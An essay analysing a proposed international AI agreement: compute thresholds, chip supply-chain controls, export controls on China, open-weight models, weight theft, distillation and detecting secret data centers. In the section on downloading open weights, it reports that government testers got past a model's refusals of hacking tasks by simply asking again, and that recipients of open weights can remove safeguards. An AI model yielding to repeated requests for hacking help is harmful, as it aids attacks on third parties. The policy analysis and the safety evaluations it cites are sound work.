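A third party that wanted to make its own AI chips would depend on a much longer chain of suppliers. The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Scher and colleagues note that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a glowing plasma. Mirrors then focus the plasma's light onto a disc of silicon in the pattern of the circuit. The light's very short wavelength lets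 a factory draw extremely narrow lines in a single exposure.

Fabs use the machines to print dozens of layers, adding or etching away material between printings. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that most AI chips come from one generation of its technology, called five-nanometer, which probably only two or three plants can produce. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two or three companies dominate that market. Nvidia, an American company that owns no fabs, designs the vast majority of AI chips.

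MIRI's draft would use this concentration. Inspectors would follow chips from memory and processor production through packaging, testing and assembly to installation in a registered data center. Any plant where they could not track chips would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually buy chips, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile enough chips to suddenly pursue banned AI development.

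Nuclear suppliers never had such a concentrated market to control. AI Frontiers therefore seems too pessimistic about restricting the supply of chips and too generous to the nuclear regime, whose two hardest targets made their own enriched uranium and plutonium. Its argument that the dominance of a few chip firms is temporary is stronger, and whether it holds depends mainly on China.

Chips are easier to replace than fissile material. A developer can use more of an older chip or repurpose processors designed for other work, though the slower chips and connections make training less efficient. Scher and colleagues anticipate this by including hardware that can be repurposed in their definition of AI chips. They also concede that if a method other than deep learning, the current approach based on large neural networks, succeeded, it would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement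 "would not be robust" to this.

### How much compute a project needs

MIRI's draft sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP. The limit would be 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

A project could reach the main limit with surprisingly few chips. Suppose it has 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40 percent of its rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ per second, so the run takes

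10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. Almost any government and many companies could afford that, which is why the draft requires members to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

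Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe, given the algorithms of mid-2025. Reaching that limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in mid-2025, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The harder problem is that several more years of research could let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

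Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the required compute falls. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 results from 38 tests. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 per year. Each year, the compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

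e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, in three years. That is half of MIRI's limit, and the 1,000 chips would complete that much computation in about two weeks.

Other estimates differ widely. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including gains from post-training.

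| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the cost falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

In the bottom row, 16 H100s could do in about eight hours what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. It is hard to believe that rate could last three years, and even the sixfold figure is questionable as a forecast for several reasons.

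One problem is that Ho and colleagues had only twelve Llama models from which to estimate *k*, and the three generations gave quite different results. Their full range for the yearly gain runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a coalition would have to keep good data, as well as good algorithms, from outsiders.

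Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A company with a huge cluster would see rapid progress, while a group with a few dozen chips would see very little.

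*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited developers with a lot of compute. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When the researchers removed well-known improvements from small models, first one at a time and then together, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total for small runs under 100-fold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers calculate that this advantage keeps growing with scale.

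This helps a coalition, but only to a degree. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is much larger, about three times the size of GPT-3's training run in 2020, so a project just under MIRI's limit would still get much of the benefit. Scale dependence therefore protects more against hobbyists and criminal gangs than against a state with a thousand chips.

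The agreement might also slow progress. Leading companies find many of their improvements by running experiments on large clusters, and Gundlach and colleagues think that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the historical gains. If those companies stopped these experiments, outsiders would have fewer new ideas to copy. But they would still have everything already published and whatever departing employees remembered.

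The coalition could lower its limits in response to efficiency gains. But to hold capability constant against a sixfold yearly gain, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years. That is below the level at which the draft now requires any approval, and 16 H100s could reach it in less than four days. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous even if the yearly gain were only threefold, so they want to restrict AI research as well as chips.

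Figures from Anthropic suggest that training a frontier model already takes less compute than many people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released data on its training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had been much higher. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some strong models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

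On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that one of those had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right and newer methods cut that by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. The judgment depends on how much compute the first truly dangerous model will need. A coalition may have many years before small clusters matter if that figure is 10²⁸ FLOP, but only two or three if it is 10²⁶.

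A limit on FLOP also has to count every stage of training. Kaplan's data show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, yet o3 scored 149 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4o only 127. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. MIRI's draft counts this training, but a group that starts from a downloaded open-weight model can skip the first stage. With 1,000 chips, it would use up its whole allowance of 10²³ FLOP in about three days.

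### What chip controls have done to China

The nearest test of a chip chokepoint is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China Nvidia's best AI chips or the equipment to make similar ones. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of their own chipmaking machines. China has more money and engineers than any likely third party, so its experience shows how well a strong target can cope.

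Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the American limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them in about two months, using three times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. The United States banned sales of that version to China in 2023. It stopped sales of the next one, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed them again a few months later. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, President Trump said he would let China buy the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. These reversals could somewhat reassure a government that suspected it might be the next target.

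Smugglers supplied others. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest estimate is large relative to a fixed compute limit. If one buyer had all 10,000 chips and they were as fast as the H100s in the example above, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

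The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and much of the trade went through middlemen in countries where the chips were legal. If Malaysia and Singapore joined a worldwide agreement and registered every chip from factory to data center, smugglers would have far fewer places to buy. But the coalition could tolerate only a tiny leak, because a thousand missing chips could be enough for a forbidden training run. Losing one chip in a hundred hardly affects a policy meant to keep America ahead.

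Chinese companies also rented chips they could not import. American rules mostly controlled where a chip went, so a company in Shanghai could legally train a model on Nvidia hardware in a Malaysian data center. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since November 19, 2026 required a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. MIRI's draft would at first let non-members keep renting chips inside member countries, under monitoring, though members could ban this too. Rental may suit a coalition better than sales, because the owner of a rented chip can switch it off.

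China is trying to make its own chips. Without EUV machines, its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to expose each fine layer several times on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more of the chips. SMIC makes processors for Huawei's Ascend line, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had also obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through an intermediary. High-bandwidth memory has been another bottleneck since the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

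The most important missing piece is the EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

It is hard to say how much these controls have achieved. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, three years after the controls began, that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States. Without the controls, the gap might have closed, so they may well have preserved an American lead, as Washington wanted. But they did not keep Chinese developers below 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's agreement would need to keep every third party below that level.

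### A chokepoint in American hands

The ownership of the chip supply chain is its most awkward feature for a US-Chinese condominium. The indispensable companies are in the United States and in places that rely on it for protection, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington can ask these companies to cut off a customer, but Beijing can't, and China is the customer they have cut off.

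When the Security Council restricted nuclear supplies to Iran and North Korea, each of its permanent members had long since made its own fissile material. China could therefore vote to withhold centrifuge parts from Iran without giving anyone control over its own arsenal. If China joined an AI agreement today, however, it would be helping to guard a chip supply chain that the United States has spent four years using against it.

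China's response to that pressure also weakens the chokepoint for everyone else. The controls have given China a strong reason to build the entire supply chain at home. Once it can do so cheaply and in quantity, a third party that Washington has cut off will have another supplier. AI Frontiers makes the general point that export controls provide a temporary advantage and give competitors an incentive to find substitutes.

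MIRI's draft could make China still more suspicious. It would restrict research into better AI chips and chipmaking methods, and it would let the United States and China each veto sales of chipmaking machines to the other. Both rules formally treat the two countries equally, but they would keep China several years behind in chipmaking unless the United States agreed to let it catch up. To gain China's cooperation against third parties, the United States might have to give up part of its current advantage by offering China more chips or machines, under inspection.

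Taiwan adds another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might work for fabs, although Beijing cares much more about Taiwan's chips than it did about Taiwan's reactors.

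If the two powers overcame all this, they would have an unusually strong position, because China is the only country outside the American-led group that is close to having a complete supply chain for AI chips. With China in the agreement, a third party would have no obvious place to buy new chips.

### How long a chip shortage would last

A third party would also find it very hard to make the missing input itself, as Iran did. Iran's first centrifuges followed a design from the 1970s. An EUV machine has around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and ASML took about two decades to bring the technology to market. A fab also needs many other specialized machines and staff with years of experience running them. Scher and colleagues think that hardly anyone could copy this chain in secret. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the plants that make them, a country might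 need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires.

Defenders of chip controls can also point out that chips age. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a state that has made enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at only a few years. On this view, a coalition does not have to find every chip a third party already owns, because without new supplies the stock will wear out.

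A project that cannot replace its chips will eventually lose computing power as they fail, but this may not happen fast enough to stop it. Data centers usually replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A project under sanctions could not buy newer ones and would keep the old ones running. When Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, that would amount to losing about 9 percent of the chips in a year. At that rate, 1,000 chips would shrink to about 620 in five years, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 46 days instead of 29.

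Over the same five years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 243, and a sixfold gain would cut it by a factor of nearly 8,000. Chip controls would therefore work best against a country that had few chips when the controls began. They would work against a country that already had several thousand only if the coalition could also slow the spread of better training methods.

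## Finished models can be copied

Chip controls can keep a third party from making a frontier model, but they do little to stop it from obtaining a finished one. The nuclear regime could focus on preventing production because bombs and their material have to be physically transported. No government is known to have sold or given away a finished nuclear weapon. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but all the warheads had gone back to Russia by the end of 1996.

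A trained model is a file, and copying it leaves the original where it was. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in

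(2.8 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 22,400 seconds,

or a little over six hours.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. The point about models is hard to dispute, but there is a famous counterexample to the one about shipments.

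### What the Khan network sold

The Khan network, which had helped Iran and North Korea with enrichment, also supplied Libya. It operated for about sixteen years before Western governments broke it up. Along with designs, it sold surplus Pakistani machines, and parts from workshops and traders in Europe, Dubai and Malaysia. Libya, its most ambitious customer, wanted a complete enrichment plant. From 1997, Libya received sample centrifuges, uranium in gas form and drawings of a bomb, and it ordered parts for 10,000 more centrifuges.

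Designs and samples were not enough for any of the three buyers to produce weapons-grade uranium within a year or two. Iran took nineteen years to reach even reactor grade, and North Korea took roughly a decade to build its centrifuge hall. After six years, Libya had run only a few small test groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. The rotor of Khan's basic model turns about a thousand times a second, and a slight imbalance can wreck it. Engineers have to make thousands of these machines, connect them with leak-tight pipes and feed them a corrosive gas, which takes experience they could not get from drawings.

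The hardware could also be intercepted in transit. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its program that December, and in January an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee.

Nobody could recover the network's files in the same way. Investigators found weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized, but the IAEA reported in 2008 that members of the network had held a good deal of weapons information in electronic form, and other copies may still exist. This leak was survivable because the files were only instructions, and a buyer still had to do the industrial work. Model weights are the product of that work, so an AI equivalent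 of Khan could send customers a finished model.

### Downloading open weights

The simplest way to obtain a model is to download an open-weight one, and the recipient can then remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again.

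How far behind the frontier this leaves the recipient depends on the test. Like AISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the best open one when it came out in June. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks overall capability and lists a separate result on hacking skill. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* records how long it took for an open model to match a closed model's score on 17 tests.

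| Source | Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
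| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work, because developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes by accident when its questions end up in the training data. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a public set of high-school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

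All these figures compare release dates. Companies finish their models some time before releasing them, so the figures understate how far open models lag behind what the leading laboratories have in-house. Even so, a lag of four to ten months is very short by nuclear standards. An open model is also available to everyone at once, including groups that could never have trained such a model themselves.

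### Stealing weights

A thief can get a closed model with no lag, or even one its developer has not yet released. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists better company security among the ways to keep dangerous models from spreading, but thinks it is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Criminal gangs and poorer governments would find theft harder, though an insider could help them.

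A leaked model can spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on an internet forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove the copies. A state that stole a model would have more reason than a leaker would to keep it to itself.

The size of the file can slow theft over a network. If a laboratory let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store the weights, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take 280 days. But a company that serves millions of customers has to keep copies in many data centers, and an employee with physical access could carry out a drive.

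A thief can run and adapt a stolen model, but building a successor also takes the training methods and data. Scher notes that the methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to secure.

### Distillation

A third party can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. It sends the better model (the teacher) many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's skills without the long trial and error that first produced them.

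DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model, to train smaller open models from other companies. One of these, with 32 billion weights, then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the training took about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

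which 16 H100s could do in about three days, and which is well below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

Distillation usually leaves the student weaker than its teacher, especially on problems unlike the examples. It also requires access to the teacher, which a company can limit by hiding its model's reasoning and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, although determined customers can open more. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation explains much of the small gap between open and closed models, better policing of accounts would widen that gap, but it would not prevent distillation from models whose weights are already public.

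### What a copy is worth without many chips

Defenders of chip controls can reply that copying gives recipients only older capabilities and that they still need chips to run the model. How much these limits matter depends on what the recipient wants to do.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips can run a copy of Kimi K3 if engineers compress each of its weights to half a byte, which usually reduces quality slightly. The compressed model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and the chips have about 2.3 terabytes in total. H200s calculate no faster than H100s, so this cluster would be just small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's draft. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

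Running many copies of a model, however, takes many chips. DeepSeek disclosed that over one day in February 2025 it ran its entire chatbot and developer service on an average of about 1,800 chips, which generated 168 billion tokens. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day, so those chips could have supported about 39,000 such agents. A million agents would have needed about 47,000 chips, and more for a larger model. At the same efficiency, 16 chips could support about 340 agents, though a cluster that small would probably be less efficient. A country that wanted copied models to run its economy or armed forces would therefore still depend on the chip supply.

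A few hundred agents could do serious harm, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The older GLM-5.2 was tested on a more ambitious task, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Up to the eleventh step, it kept pace with a leading closed model from February, but then it stalled. The attempt cost about $46, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

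The age of a copied capability also matters less after a halt. While the leaders keep improving their models, the recipient stays months behind, and defenders can use that time to prepare. If the United States and China stopped, everything published before the agreement would remain in circulation, and defenders would no longer gain newer tools while recipients caught up. Every open release before an agreement therefore permanently raises the capability that outsiders start with.

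MIRI thinks the greater danger is that someone who obtains a model could use it to help make a better one. A stolen bomb, by contrast, would not help its owner enrich uranium. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Once they can do this research well, a secret project will need only weights and unmonitored chips, not human experts.

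Copying could also help the coalition. AI Frontiers argues against nonproliferation on the grounds that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, those uses escape control and governments have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. But a government that can download a useful model for free also has less reason to pay for a frontier training run. If the coalition fears only superintelligence, it might gladly let everyone have today's models.

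### Controlling the publishers

Sanctions can make a government surrender equipment, but they cannot make it prove that it has deleted a file. Before the UN lifted its sanctions under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A government that promised to erase a model could keep a copy on a hidden drive. The coalition would never know whether the government had complied, so it would have no good time to lift the sanctions.

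Control therefore has to rely on regulating the companies that publish models and on security inside the leading powers. In one respect, this approach suits a US-Chinese agreement better than chip controls do. Most of the companies that can train models near the frontier are in those two countries, so each government could license its own publishers without depending on the other for supplies. Each could also easily check the other's compliance, because anyone can see a published model.

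China has begun to create a licensing system. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register certain transfers abroad. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine feature, a large model's core technology would be restricted under the proposal if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten.

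These thresholds would catch several of China's best models, but the draft announcement by 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, has a large exemption for technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public.

That exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a file, but the ministry can choose how to treat future releases. It would give nearly automatic licenses for open-sourcing AI technology, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for China's state news agency. A Chinese company could need a full license to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, yet get almost immediate permission to publish the same model to the world. The draft bans the export of some technology, including AI methods for generating malicious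 code and models trained on what China classes as core data. The ministry also says it wants to keep dangerous tools from non-state actors. But it promises easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is nearly the opposite of denying AI to third parties.

Beijing could still use the system to restrain publishers later, since even an automatic license gives it notice of a release. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received permission for open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). In July, officials also discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. That month, Xi publicly called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack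 Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese policy has long insisted on both openness and control. Publishing models also brings Chinese companies customers abroad, and a crackdown would hurt that business.

The United States does not control publication either. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). If only one of the two powers restricted its publishers, third parties would download the other's models.

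The two powers would find it harder to cooperate against theft. Neither could easily confirm that the other's laboratories were secure without inspecting their defenses, and the inspectors would learn how to steal the model weights in the process.

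## Detecting a secret program and measuring its progress

Before a coalition can sanction, sabotage or bomb a project, it has to learn that the project exists, find the site, work out what people do there and judge how far they have got, all early enough to act. Nuclear inspectors have methods for each task, but Iran and North Korea still surprised them. A coalition could find a very large AI data center about as easily as a reactor, but it would struggle to tell what the chips were doing, how good the resulting models were and how much time remained to stop the project.

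### How inspectors follow uranium and plutonium

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. A government that has accepted inspections declares how much nuclear material it holds, in what form and where. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples and check that the figures balance:

unexplained loss = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of material unaccounted for is never exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors look for a loss too large for such errors to explain. But if a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could disappear without anyone being sure, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. The agency therefore also seals containers and installs cameras to record whether anyone has moved material between visits. It calls this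 unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Bookkeeping covers only what a government declares. To look for undeclared work, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles too small to see. In 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportions of the two show when the plutonium was separated. Samples from Yongbyon showed that North Korea had separated it several times. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared nothing above 60 percent. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation.

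An underground nuclear test shakes the ground around the world. For a test in hard rock, a common rule relates the seismic magnitude to the size of the explosion:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The international monitoring network measured magnitudes of 4.1 for North Korea's first test and 6.1 for its sixth. The rule for converting magnitude to yield gives about 0.3 and 160 kilotons. Seismology was less useful in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that year's test-ban treaty did not ban underground tests.

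Kilograms and enrichment levels also give governments a shared measure of progress. From them, anyone can estimate breakout time, the time a state needs to get from its present position to enough material for one weapon:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ work the centrifuges can do per year

The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 basic centrifuges, each of which could do about 0.9 units of separative work a year. Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, which would have taken these centrifuges about 1.2 years. Using the small stockpile Iran was allowed to keep would have cut this to about a year, the American negotiators' goal. Washington and Tehran disagreed about Iran's intentions, but they could negotiate using the same numbers.

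### Natanz, Yongbyon and Isfahan

These methods work much less well when a government hides a site or shuts inspectors out. In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Inspectors who visited the following February found a pilot plant and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran argued that its silence broke no rule, since it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA now expects governments to tell it as soon as they decide to build, but Iran stopped following that rule in 2021.

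Yongbyon was a different kind of failure, because outsiders knew about the site and even the building, but not what was inside. Satellites had watched the complex for decades, and foreign experts had worked there until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Within about nineteen months, North Korean engineers had fitted an existing building with the centrifuge hall they showed Hecker.

Iran declared the plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when Israel began its bombing campaign. Al-Monitor reports that in November 2026 the IAEA told its members it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe that it lies in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes satellite images of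 vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance, but the images do not show what the vehicles carried. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) describes activity at bombed enrichment plants that inspectors also could not explain.

The IAEA also says it can no longer give any information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent and inferred the rest, partly from past operating records. The agency has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges properly since February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that make them. It therefore lacks current figures for both the stockpile and the centrifuges, the two numbers needed to calculate breakout time.

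In a statement quoted by Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, the United States and three European governments complained that by November 2026 the IAEA had been without continuity of knowledge in Iran for a year and a half. The only inspections there in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA normally tries to check near-weapons-grade material about once a month.

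Even so, outsiders usually discovered Iran's secret plants in time to respond. Natanz became public more than three years before Iran announced it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Western leaders revealed Fordow in September 2009, about two years before it began enriching. Centrifuge plants take years to build and run, so a late discovery can still be useful.

### Finding a data center

An H100 chip and its share of the servers, network and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all that power turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Large clusters also leave records of land purchases, building permits, grid connections and chip orders worth billions of dollars.

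These signs help less as clusters get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. A center of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building this small with one stands out. At one megawatt, the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt cluster fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

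The table shows these signs and the time each cluster would need for two training runs, assuming H100s operate at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
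| 100,000 | 140 MW | A major industrial site | 7 hours | 29 days |

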